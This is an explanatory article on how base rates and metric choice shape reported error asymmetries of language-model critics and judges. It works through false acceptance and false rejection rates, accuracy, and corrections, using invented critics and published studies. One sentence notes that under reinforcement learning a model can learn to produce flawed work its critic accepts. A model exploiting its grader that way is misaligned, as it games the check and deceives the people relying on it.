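# Base rates and metric choice in reporting the error asymmetries of language-model critics

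## What a critic's two errors are, and what the base rate is

A language-model critic is a large language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution, then accepts or rejects the solution. Researchers also call it a verifier, a validator or a judge. Many published studies report that critics accept flawed work more readily than they reject sound work. How large this asymmetry looks depends on the critic, the share of test items that were correct, and the score the evaluators chose to report.

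*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a typical set-up. One model, the generator, writes a solution. A second model, the critic, reads the problem and the solution without an answer key, writes out its reasoning, and ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect". In other set-ups the critic also receives a reference answer or a checklist, but it gives the same binary verdict.

### Where the verdicts go

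Critics are commonly used to filter answers. Zhou and colleagues have a generator attempt each problem 64 times, run the critic on every attempt, and keep only the attempts it accepts. If the critic is better than chance, the accepted attempts contain a larger share of correct answers than the full set.

Critics also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors in this role. Some of the checkers are language models, and others are plain programs that compare answers or run tests. Grading is a third use. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that read the record of a computer-using agent's run, with its screenshots, actions and reasoning, and decide whether the agent finished its task.

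Language models also serve as reviewers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) has models decide whether code meets a written requirement, and categorizes the reasons they give for wrongly rejecting code: unsupported claims of runtime errors, efficiency demands absent from the requirement, and nonexistent off-by-one mistakes. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, runs critics over its products' output and sends the cases they flag to human analysts (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, 2026).

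Which error does more harm depends on how the critic is used. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) deals with critics that screen candidate solutions in scientific discovery before a human expert looks at them. Valid candidates are rare there, so the paper's objective is to reject as many invalid candidates as possible while keeping the loss of valid ones under a fixed limit. In reinforcement learning, accepting invalid work is usually the more harmful error, because a model can learn to produce the flawed work that its critic accepts.

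### Four outcomes, two error rates

Every item in a test set is either correct or flawed, and the critic either accepts it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Item is correct** | right | false rejection |
| **Item is flawed** | false acceptance | right |

The test set's labels determine the row, and the critic's verdict determines the column. In OSReward, three people label each run and senior reviewers resolve disagreements, while Zhou and colleagues compare the final answer with a known one. Evaluators also need a rule for the occasional case where the critic gives no usable verdict, for instance because it reaches its length limit while still reasoning. Zhou and colleagues count such a case as half an acceptance and half a rejection.

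Four rates follow from the table, along with one number that describes the test set:

- False acceptance rate (FAR) = flawed items accepted ÷ all flawed items.
- False rejection rate (FRR) = correct items rejected ÷ all correct items.
- True positive rate (TPR) = correct items accepted ÷ all correct items = 1 − FRR.
- True negative rate (TNR) = flawed items rejected ÷ all flawed items = 1 − FAR.
- Base rate (π) = correct items ÷ all items.

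FAR uses only the bottom row of the table, and FRR uses only the top row. Doubling the number of correct items therefore does not change FAR. It also does not change FRR, apart from sampling noise, provided the new correct items resemble the old ones.

The base rate π depends on where the items came from and how the evaluators picked them, not on the critic, and it varies widely. Zhou and colleagues draw eight responses from each pool of 64, four correct and four incorrect where the pool allows it, which puts π near 50% by design. In OSReward, 43% of the runs are successes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a study of panels of language-model judges that vote on code, has a base rate of 80.4%. At MagicSchool, nearly all output is sound, so π is close to 100%.

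### Two invented critics

Some arithmetic is easier with fixed characters. Critic L (lenient) has a FAR of 40% and an FRR of 5%. Critic E (even-handed) has 20% for both. Give each of them the same 1,000 solutions, 500 correct and 500 flawed, so that π = 0.5:

| | L accepts | L rejects | E accepts | E rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Correct** | 475 | 25 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
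| **Flawed** | 200 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| **All** | 675 | 325 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

L makes 225 mistakes and E makes 200. L accepts 675 items, well above the 500 correct items in the set. E accepts 500, but 100 of those are incorrect.

L's 25 false rejections are 5% of the correct items, 2.5% of all items, and 7.7% of the items L rejected. Only the 5% is a false rejection rate (FRR), but all three kinds of percentage appear in the literature, often under similar names. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, report that over 38% of the model-generated responses they studied "suffer from false negatives". Gupta and Joshi describe the same audit as one of 226,000 *rejected* responses, of which 38.5% were correct. On that description, the figure is a share of rejections, like L's 7.7%. Calculating the FRR would also require the number of correct responses that the checker accepted.

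### Which class is "positive"

The names of the two errors depend on which class is called positive, and authors in this field have not settled on one. Xu and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, so a false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejected. Authors looking for defects tend to treat the defect as positive, which makes a false negative a defect that the checker missed. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) follows this usage, with "unmet" as the positive class.

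| What the critic did | If "correct" is positive | If "flawed" is positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a flawed item | false positive | false negative |
| Rejected a correct item | false negative | false positive |

Papers differ on which error they call a false positive and which a false negative, so the rates are easy to misread. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which has language models check software requirements against a list of quality criteria, reports a false negative rate of 1.00 in every run for the criterion "Necessary", meaning that the model missed every defect of that kind. In TinyV's terms, the same rate would mean that the model had rejected every good requirement. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that false positives, meaning sound output that the critic flagged, are the dominant failure of a mature set of evaluators. Gupta and Joshi also warn about false positives, but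 they mean flawed output that the critic let through.

Below, "correct" is the positive class unless stated otherwise. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" keep their meanings whichever class is positive.

### What a claim of acceptance bias asserts

A critic shows acceptance bias on a test set when its FAR on that set is higher than its FRR. Critic L shows this bias, with a FAR of 40% and an FRR of 5%, but Critic E does not. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use "agreeableness" for much the same pattern, a high TPR with a low TNR.

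Showing that a critic has an acceptance bias requires both of its error rates. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that verifiers are biased toward accepting incorrect solutions produced by themselves or by their own model family. As worded, this finding is about incorrect solutions. Whether it shows acceptance bias in the sense used here depends on how often the same verifiers reject correct solutions.

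Even when both rates are known, authors who call critics "lenient" may be answering any of at least three different questions.

Comparing FAR with FRR shows whether a critic errs at a higher rate on flawed items than on correct ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which examines models that check their own answers to questions about medical images, instead compares odds (the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error). The odds that a verifier erred were 56.2 times as high when the answer under review was wrong as when it was right (95% confidence interval 51.1 to 61.9). Critic L's odds ratio is (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.05/0.95), or about 12.7, and Critic E's is 1. By this measure, the medical verifiers' errors were much more lopsided than L's.

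Some models err in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) that accepts 2.0% of flawed responses and rejects 39.2% of correct ones. The flawed responses in that test were artificially corrupted, though, and may have been easier to catch than natural mistakes.

The sizes of the two classes, as well as the error rates, determine whether the critic makes more false acceptances or false rejections in total. Among *N* items, the critic makes *N*(1 − π) × FAR false acceptances and *N*π × FRR false rejections. At π = 0.5, the higher rate always produces the larger total, but at other base rates it may not.

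*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* reports that on queries where the panel's vote was close enough for one judge to tip it, the panels accepted 53.6% of the incorrect code and rejected 33.7% of the correct code. Measured by these rates, the panels were biased toward acceptance. But 80.4% of the code in the study is correct, and if the same share holds among the close votes, 1,000 of them would contain about 105 false acceptances and 271 false rejections.

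MagicSchool's case is more extreme. Rohlfs and colleagues observe that once real failures become rare, a 1% error rate on sound output produces far more false alarms than there are failures. Suppose 2 outputs in 1,000 are broken. A critic that wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about ten false alarms. Even if it missed both broken outputs, for a FAR of 100%, its false rejections would outnumber its false acceptances by about five to one. MagicSchool saw a similar imbalance before the team recalibrated its critics, when only 24 of 4,002 flags on a benchmark of synthetic cases pointed to real failures.

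Ordinary phrases like "more often" can refer to either error rates or error totals, as when Sun and colleagues write that judges accept failed runs far more often than they reject successful ones. Since 57% of their runs are failures, a critic with the same error rate on failed and successful runs would make 57 false acceptances for every 43 false rejections.

It is harder to tell whether the critic leans towards accepting solutions, meaning that its threshold for acceptance is low, because a high FAR can arise in two ways. One critic might rate a flawed proof as only somewhat likely to be right and accept it anyway, because its prompt or its training set a low threshold. Another might rate the same proof as almost certainly right, because its reasoning missed the error. Raising the threshold helps with the first critic and does little for the second. *One-Sided Verification* makes the related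 point that, for critics that output a score, moving the threshold trades one error for the other without making the critic better at telling valid solutions from invalid ones.

Engineers sometimes deliberately bias a critic toward one of its two errors. The MagicSchool team added text to many of its grading instructions telling the critic to pass an output whenever the violation is a judgment call. For most evaluators, it also required several runs to agree before counting a case as a failure. To check that the critics could still detect serious problems after such changes, the team kept a separate set of 570 synthetic cases with unmistakable violations.

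Some authors define leniency separately from the false-accept and false-reject rates. The glossary of *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives each its own entry and defines leniency as the judge's average total minus the true total, where a total is the number of checklist elements present in an answer. This difference equals false acceptances minus false rejections, averaged over answers, so it depends on the base rate as well as on the two error rates. On the 1,000 items above, L makes 175 more false acceptances than false rejections, and E makes equal numbers of each.

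The survey by Gupta and Joshi shows how easily the three questions are confused. It defines each error rate within its own class, as FAR and FRR are here, and then states that model-based verifiers "lean towards accepting". Its first evidence is a verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Those figures come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports 168 false positives and 81 false negatives among 500 items. They are shares of all items, so they are relevant to the question about totals, but the survey uses them to support a claim about leaning.

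Converting these figures to FAR and FRR requires the base rate, which the survey does not give. If half of the 500 answers were correct, FAR was 67% and FRR 32%. If only a quarter were correct, FAR was 45% and FRR was higher, at 65%. The two rates are equal at a base rate of about 33%. The true base rate was probably above that, since a small model trained in the same paper solves around 70% of MATH-500, so the verifier probably erred more often on flawed answers than on correct ones. Even then, the two rates would not show whether it was leaning towards acceptance or missing the flaws.

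## How accuracy hides false acceptance when most items are correct

Accuracy is the share of a critic's verdicts that are right. Among *N* items, *N*π are correct, and the critic accepts a share TPR of them. The other *N*(1 − π) are flawed, and the critic rejects a share TNR of those. Adding the two groups of right verdicts and dividing by *N* gives:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR

Accuracy is a weighted average of TPR (the share of correct items the critic accepts) and TNR (the share of incorrect items it rejects). Whoever built the test set chose the weights by deciding how many items of each kind to include. If 90% of the items are correct, TPR counts nine times as much as TNR.

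Medical researchers have the same problem, because they decide how many sick and healthy people to recruit. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) uses a study of the exercise stress test for heart disease as an example. About 65% of the study's 350 patients had the disease. The test detected 60% of the sick patients and cleared 91% of the healthy ones, for an accuracy of 71%. With the same two rates, accuracy would be about 89% in a population where 5% have the disease, and about 63% where 90% do.

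The table applies the formula to Critics L and E, and to two rules that involve no judgment at all.

| | π = 0.9 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Critic L** (FAR 40%, FRR 5%) | 91.5% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| **Critic E** (FAR 20%, FRR 20%) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Accept everything** | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| **Reject everything** | 10% | 50% | 90% |

L's error rates are the same in all three columns, but its accuracy changes with π, the share of correct items. Accuracy can also be written as TNR + π × (TPR − TNR), and TPR − TNR equals FAR − FRR. The accuracy of a critic with an acceptance bias therefore rises as π grows, and it rises faster when the bias is larger. L gains 3.5 points for every 10-point increase in π. E has no bias, so its accuracy does not change.

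### Where the ranking reverses

L beats E by 11.5 points at π = 0.9 and loses by 16.5 points at π = 0.1. To find where two critics tie, let critic 1 be the one with the higher TPR and critic 2 the one with the higher TNR:

π* = (TNR₂ − TNR₁) ÷ [(TNR₂ − TNR₁) + (TPR₁ − TPR₂)]

Critic L's false acceptance rate is 0.20 higher than critic E's, and its false rejection rate is 0.15 lower. The two are therefore equally accurate when the share of correct items is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.15), or about 0.57. Evaluators choosing by accuracy would pick L if 60% of their test items were correct and E if half were. If one critic is better on both error rates, it is more accurate at every base rate.

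A comparison in *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this situation. The paper tests GPT-4o as a judge against its own verifier, also called CLUE, which classifies a solution from the internal activations of the model that wrote it. On the model Polaris-4B's solutions to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, CLUE had an accuracy of 81.1%, and GPT-4o, which read only the text after the model's reasoning, had 80.1%. But GPT-4o rejected more of the wrong solutions (63.1% against 51.3%), while CLUE accepted more of the right ones (89.5% against 84.3%). With these rates, CLUE is more accurate only when more than about 69% of the solutions are correct, and the published figures imply that close to 80% were. On an evenly split set, GPT-4o would have an accuracy of 73.7% and CLUE 70.4%. CLUE's lead is larger in the paper's other comparisons, so the paper's overall case for CLUE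 doesn't depend on this one.

In the same results, one judge's accuracy rose while the share of wrong solutions it caught fell. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.2% on solutions by Nemotron-1.5B, a smaller model, and 73.0% on solutions by Polaris-4B. Its TNR was 58.3% on Nemotron's solutions and 34.4% on Polaris's, while its TPR was 60.8% and 85.1%. Solving the accuracy formula for π gives a base rate of about 36% for Nemotron's solutions and 76% for Polaris's. If the base rate had stayed at 36%, GPT-4o's TPR and TNR on Polaris's solutions would have given an accuracy of about 53%, lower than its 59.2% on Nemotron's.

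### What a constant verdict scores

A critic that accepts every item has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, so its accuracy equals π, the share of items that are correct. A critic that rejects every item has an accuracy of 1 − π. An accuracy figure means little without these two baselines.

The argument goes back to weather forecasting. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results in 1884 showing that 96.6% of his 2,803 tornado forecasts were right. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had correctly predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes but also raised 72 false alarms.

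A critic can be less accurate than a constant verdict for the same reason. It is more accurate than "accept everything" only if it rejects more flawed items than correct ones, which requires π to be below TNR ÷ (TNR + FRR), or about 92% for L and 80% for E. It is more accurate than "reject everything" only if it accepts more correct items than flawed ones, which requires π to be above FAR ÷ (FAR + TPR), or about 30% for L and 20% for E. At π = 0.9, accepting everything is 90% accurate, so L's 91.5% is only 1.5 points better than having no critic, and E's 80% is 10 points worse.

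Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend always reporting the score of the best system that knows nothing about the inputs. Their example is a system with 90% accuracy on data where 95% of the samples belong to one class, so always choosing that class would score 95%. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) includes this comparison in the score by dividing a system's expected cost by that of the best constant decision. When both errors cost the same, this is the error rate divided by the smaller of π and 1 − π. At π = 0.9, L scores 0.85 and E scores 2.0. A system that scores above 1 is worse than the best constant decision, and the paper recommends discarding it.

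That advice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Finley's forecasts contained 95 errors against 51 for the constant forecast, but the constant forecast would have missed all 51 tornadoes. Weighting a missed tornado more heavily than a false alarm could easily reverse the result. Similarly, a critic that is less accurate than accepting everything may still be worth running if accepting flawed work does enough harm.

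The two constant scores always add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other. Reporting both is still useful because which one is harder to beat changes at π = 0.5. The scores also give the base rate, π. A reader who knows π, the accuracy and one of the two error rates can calculate the other error rate.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) provides a good example of this kind of reporting. It compares several proof checkers on three benchmarks, lists the valid and invalid proofs in each, and gives the share of invalid proofs that each checker rejects while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. A score of 0 means that only accepting every proof stays within that limit. A plain judge using gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on two benchmarks and 54.4% on the third, Hard2Verify. Of the 200 proofs in Hard2Verify, 163 are invalid, so a checker needs more than 81.5% accuracy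 there to do better than rejecting everything.

### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models can have high accuracy and still accept invalid items very often. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs that students had submitted for 69 high-school assignments. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, including its own. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Feedback counted as invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Suggestions about code quality and redundant explanations counted as valid.

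The six generators produced 5,973 labelled items, of which 453 (about 7.5%) were invalid, so π is about 92.5% overall. By generator, π ranges from 86.5% for GPT-4's feedback to 95.4% for Claude Opus 3's.

Most of the validators had a TPR above 96%, but their TNR was typically below 25%. In other words, they accepted at least three-quarters of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues note that high overall accuracy often masks this gap. The formula shows how completely it can do so. A validator with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% scores:

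0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.907

Accepting every item would give 92.5% accuracy, because only 75 of every 1,000 items are invalid. This validator catches about 19 of those 75 and wrongly rejects 37 valid items.

Of the 14 validators, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching invalid feedback, with a TNR of 53.5%, but it had the lowest TPR, 83.8%. The table compares it with the typical validator and a voting rule, per 1,000 items at π = 0.925. The error counts and accuracies are calculated from the published rates.

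| | TPR | TNR | False rejections | False acceptances | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Accept everything** | 100% | 0% | 0 | 75 | 92.5% |
| **Typical validator** | 96% | 25% | 37 | 56 | 90.7% |
| **Minority veto** | 95.5% | 30.9% | 42 | 52 | 90.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 83.8% | 53.5% | 150 | 35 | 81.5% |

The rule that catches no invalid items has the highest accuracy in the table, and the validator that catches the most has the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be more accurate than the typical validator on any set where fewer than 70% of the items were valid.

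Combining the validators by simple majority vote, which passed feedback if at least 8 of the 14 called it valid, rejected only 19.2% of the invalid items. The validators tended to miss the same flaws. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 validators, so no vote could have caught them. The minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four validators call it invalid, raised the TNR to 30.9% with a TPR of 95.5%. Its accuracy was the same as the typical validator's to one decimal place, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the improvement.

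Jain and colleagues judged the voting rules by a different measure, the largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback from any of the six generators. The worst single validator was off by 17.6 percentage points, and the majority vote was off by 14.8 at first. Accepting everything would have been better than that majority vote, with a largest error of 13.5 points, on GPT-4's feedback.

Much of the problem came from missing or unusable verdicts. These made up about 9.7% of the validators' verdicts, often because a validator had garbled the feedback it was meant to judge. An item needed eight "valid" votes, so each missing vote counted against it. After the team's formatting repairs cut the missing share to 3.5%, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points and the veto's was 2.8. A regression that corrected the estimates for each validator's error rates did better still, at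 1.2 points when fitted on five labelled generators. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a similar correction.

These results come from only one task, and the newest validators were 2025 models. The choice of four votes for the veto also relied on the human labels, so the 2.8-point figure may make the veto look slightly better than it is. There are only 453 invalid items, so a measured TNR of 25% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. For Claude Opus 3's 40 invalid items, the margin would be about 13 points. The true margins are probably wider, because all six generators commented on the same 366 programs.

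None of this undermines the main finding, since a 70-point gap between TPR and TNR is far too large to be noise. The comparison with accepting everything is less certain, because a validator with a TNR of 25% would exceed that baseline's 92.5% accuracy if its TPR were above 98%, and some of the 14 may have managed that. Calculating the sensitivity index d′ would help show whether the validators leaned towards acceptance or missed the flaws.

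### When the test set matches use

One can reasonably defend accuracy because it estimates the chance that a verdict is right, as Opitz (2024) puts it in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. The estimate depends on the class shares of one data set, but this does no harm if the critic will judge the same kinds of items in the same shares. Ferrer and colleagues advise evaluators to aim for this match between the test data and the critic's eventual work.

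In *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, Patrone, Bedekar and colleagues (2022) treat the TPR and TNR of an antibody test as its accuracy in two degenerate populations, one where everybody is positive and one where nobody is. A test can score 100% on either rate by giving every sample the same result. The best cut-off between positive and negative also changes with prevalence, so they regard accuracy weighted by prevalence as more useful.

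When 90% of the incoming work is correct, critic L makes 85 mistakes per 1,000 items and critic E makes 200. If all mistakes are equally harmful, L is the better choice, even though its false acceptance rate (FAR) is twice as high. If we had chosen by accuracy on a balanced test set, we would have picked E.

The match is hard to maintain in practice. In Liang and colleagues' results, the base rate roughly doubled when a stronger model wrote the solutions, although the competition and the judge stayed the same. The generator is supposed to improve during reinforcement learning, so the base rate should rise while the critic is still in use.

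Even a perfect match leaves the direction of the errors unknown. L's 85 mistakes at π = 0.9 are 45 false rejections and 40 false acceptances. A critic with an FRR of 9% and a FAR of 4% would also make 85 mistakes, but 81 of them would be false rejections. Both critics score 91.5%, and only L has an acceptance bias. In fact, an accuracy of 91.5% at this base rate is compatible with any FAR from 0% to 85%, while the FRR has to be below about 9.5%. **When most items are correct, accuracy puts a tight limit on false rejection and almost none on false acceptance.**

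Choosing a critic by accuracy can favor the one that misses more violations. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that screen model responses for safety violations, on a set of 1,000 responses with 83 violations. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and Judge B caught 47. Judge B's accuracy was still higher, at about 90% against 85%, because it wrongly flagged only 69 harmless responses where Judge A flagged 133. A judge that flagged nothing would have scored 91.7%. Judge B may be the right choice if false alarms are a serious problem, but a safety team could not tell from accuracy alone that it would catch 16 fewer violations than Judge A.

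Accuracy can also hide false rejection when most items are flawed. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents, and all 19 had a higher rate of false rejection than of false acceptance. Their TPRs ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and their TNRs from 79.2% to 96.3%. A verifier that accepted 40% of valid work and rejected 90% of invalid work would have 85% accuracy at π = 0.1, but rejecting everything would score 90%. At π = 0.9, the same verifier would score 45%.

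## How error counts and acceptance rates can make an even-handed critic look biased

Accuracy does not show whether a critic makes more false acceptances or false rejections, so authors often use one of two other measures. Some compare the counts of the two errors. Others compare the share of items the critic accepts with the share that are correct. Both comparisons depend on the base rate π, and both can make an even-handed critic look lenient or harsh.

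The table gives the expected results for Critics E and L on 1,000 items.

| Critic | π | False acceptances | False rejections | Items accepted | Accepted minus correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **E** (FAR 20%, FRR 20%) | 0.25 | 150 | 50 | 350 | +100 |
| **E** | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| **E** | 0.9 | 20 | 180 | 740 | −160 |
| **L** (FAR 40%, FRR 5%) | 0.25 | 300 | 12.5 | 537.5 | +287.5 |
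| **L** | 0.5 | 200 | 25 | 675 | +175 |
| **L** | 0.9 | 40 | 45 | 895 | −5 |

Critic E accepts flawed items at the same rate as it rejects correct ones, and its error rates are the same in every row. Its error counts vary with π, the share of items that are correct. At π = 0.25, E makes three false acceptances for each false rejection and looks lenient, while at π = 0.9 it makes nine false rejections for each false acceptance and looks harsh. Critic L accepts flawed items at eight times the rate at which it rejects correct ones, but at π = 0.9 it looks balanced because it makes 40 false acceptances and 45 false rejections.

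### Dividing the base rate out of the counts

The ratio of the two counts is the ratio of the two error rates, multiplied by the ratio of flawed to correct items:

false acceptances ÷ false rejections = (FAR ÷ FRR) × (1 − π) ÷ π

Multiplying the count ratio by π ÷ (1 − π) therefore gives FAR ÷ FRR. For L, where π = 0.9, the result is (40 ÷ 45) × 9 = 8. For E, where π = 0.25, it is 3 × ⅓ = 1.

Many papers report the share of errors that are false acceptances instead of the two counts. For an even-handed critic, this share equals the proportion of flawed items in the test set, so the baseline is 1 − π, not 50%.

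Sun and colleagues report that in OSReward, a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, two-thirds of all errors are incomplete tasks accepted as finished. But 57% of the runs failed, so a judge with equal false acceptance and false rejection rates would already make 57% of its errors by accepting failed runs. If the two-thirds covers all the false acceptances, the false acceptance rate is about 1.5 times the false rejection rate. That is still a bias toward acceptance, but a smaller one than the two-to-one split in errors suggests.

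Sun and colleagues add that this error accounts for at least 48% of every judge's mistakes, and they conclude that every family of judges shares the bias. But a judge at 48% with no other false acceptances would have a FAR only about 0.7 times its FRR. Their plot of each judge's TPR against its TNR is better evidence, because neither rate depends on π. It shows a large lenient group and a smaller strict group that includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku.

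*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. Ten models judged the same 600 answers to difficult questions, with the correct answers provided. Across three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, they made 1,267 errors, 68.0% of which were false acceptances. Even-handed judges, whose false acceptance rate (FAR) equals their false rejection rate (FRR), would also reach 68% if 32% of the answers were correct. If half were correct, the same figure would mean a FAR about twice the FRR, and if a fifth were correct, a FAR about half the FRR.

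Comparing the prompts avoids this problem, since the judges read the same answers each time. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that detailed prompts make judges stricter, and the counts support this conclusion. False acceptances fell from about 330 to 249, while false rejections rose from about 76 to 226. Whatever the base rate was, the FAR fell by a quarter and the FRR roughly tripled. Most of the drop in leniency came from new false rejections, and the total number of errors rose.

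Comparisons between groups of items are less reliable. Leniency was 29.3% on the 124 answers where at least 90% of the judge set-ups, but not all, agreed, and 78.2% on the 47 more disputed answers. The judges may have behaved differently on the two groups, or the groups may contain different shares of correct answers. Some figures also come from very few errors, such as GPT-5.5's leniency of 0% on the first group, which is based on five mistakes.

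If one type of error makes up a large enough share of a critic's errors, that share can show a bias even when the base rate is unknown. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 214 errors, 97.2% were false acceptances. An even-handed critic would have a share that high only if fewer than 3% of the answers were correct.

### The acceptance rate minus the true share

A critic accepts a share TPR of the correct items and a share FAR of the flawed ones, so its acceptance rate is π × (1 − FRR) + (1 − π) × FAR. Subtracting π, the share it should have accepted, gives its excess acceptance:

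excess = FAR × (1 − π) − FRR × π

This is the number of false acceptances minus the number of false rejections, divided by the number of items. It falls in a straight line from +FAR when every item is flawed to −FRR when every item is correct, and it is zero at:

π = FAR ÷ (FAR + FRR)

The excess is zero at π = 0.5 for E and at about π = 0.89 for L, so L accepts too many items on most test sets and slightly too few when π = 0.9. An excess of zero therefore means only that the two kinds of error cancel out at that base rate, not that the critic is even-handed.

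Some papers don't subtract the true share of sound responses. *AdversaBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding prompts that make models fail, defines a judge's leniency as the fraction of "pass" votes it casts, and states that higher leniency means more missed failures. That would follow if every response were a failure, but if some are sound, a judge that passes three responses where another passes one may have correctly recognised two more sound responses.

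The word "leniency" now has at least three meanings, because *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* uses it for the excess. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose L has the same error rates on an evenly split test set and on one where 90% of the items are correct. From the first set to the second, its leniency falls from 89% to 47% as the share of errors that are lenient, rises from 67.5% to 89.5% as the share of votes that are passes, and falls from +17.5 points to −0.5 as an excess.

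The excess matters most when evaluators use a critic to score another model, since the critic's acceptance rate then becomes that model's reported accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a judge with a FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10%. This judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. A model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so the judge reports a true gap of 40 points as 24.

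### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Evaluators who know a critic's error rates can work backwards from its acceptance rate to the true share of correct items. The acceptance rate rises in a straight line from FAR, when no items are correct, to TPR, when all of them are. Solving for π gives:

estimated π = (acceptance rate − FAR) ÷ (TPR − FAR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J, since TPR − FAR equals TPR + TNR − 1.

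Suppose L accepts 620 of 1,000 solutions written by a new model, a raw score of 62%. The corrected estimate is (0.62 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.40, or about 40% of solutions correct.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. With "similar" as the positive class, GPT-5.4 had a TPR of 87.1% and a TNR of 96.8%, so its raw rate matches the true rate when about 20% of pairs are similar. For pairs of AI reviewers, the raw rate was around 20%, and the correction changed the estimate by less than one point. For pairs that included a human reviewer, the raw rates were between about 5% and 8%, and the correction lowers them to roughly 2% and 6%. GPT-5.4's false negative rate was four times its false positive rate, but it still overestimated similarity in the pairs that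 included a human because so few of them were similar.

To estimate FAR and FRR, evaluators need a calibration set of items that have both a human label and a verdict from the critic. The correction treats the human labels as correct. It also requires the critic to be better than chance, though *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states the mathematical minimum, which is that J must not be zero. A J near zero also makes the estimate unreliable, because the correction divides by J and so magnifies sampling errors. For L, whose J is 0.55, a one-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a 1.8-point error in the estimate.

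The most demanding assumption is that FAR and FRR are the same on the calibration set as on the items to be scored. The two sets don't need the same share of correct items, because each error rate is calculated within its own class. In a simulation from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 50% of the test items were correct, and the share in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, but three other estimators drifted, including one that relies on precision among accepted items, which changes with π.

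*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this, even though it proposes a competing method. Its method was off by 14 points in either direction when the calibration share was set to 30% and then 70% while the test share was about 51%. Rogan-Gladen's average error was under 0.7 points. The competing method needed fewer labels when the calibration and test sets matched.

### When the correction makes things worse

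The correction can fail if the kinds of items change, even if their proportions stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large and another judge read Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, with the final answer letter removed. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

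Gemma was more accurate, at 76.6% against 71.8%, but Mistral Large's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers, the gap grew to 33.0 points. Using the same error rates for both models divides the gap between them by J, so it can enlarge a wrong result but not reverse it.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model changed the estimated gap to −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −63.5 to +52.8. Mistral Large's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. PPI++, an alternative that starts from human labels of each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

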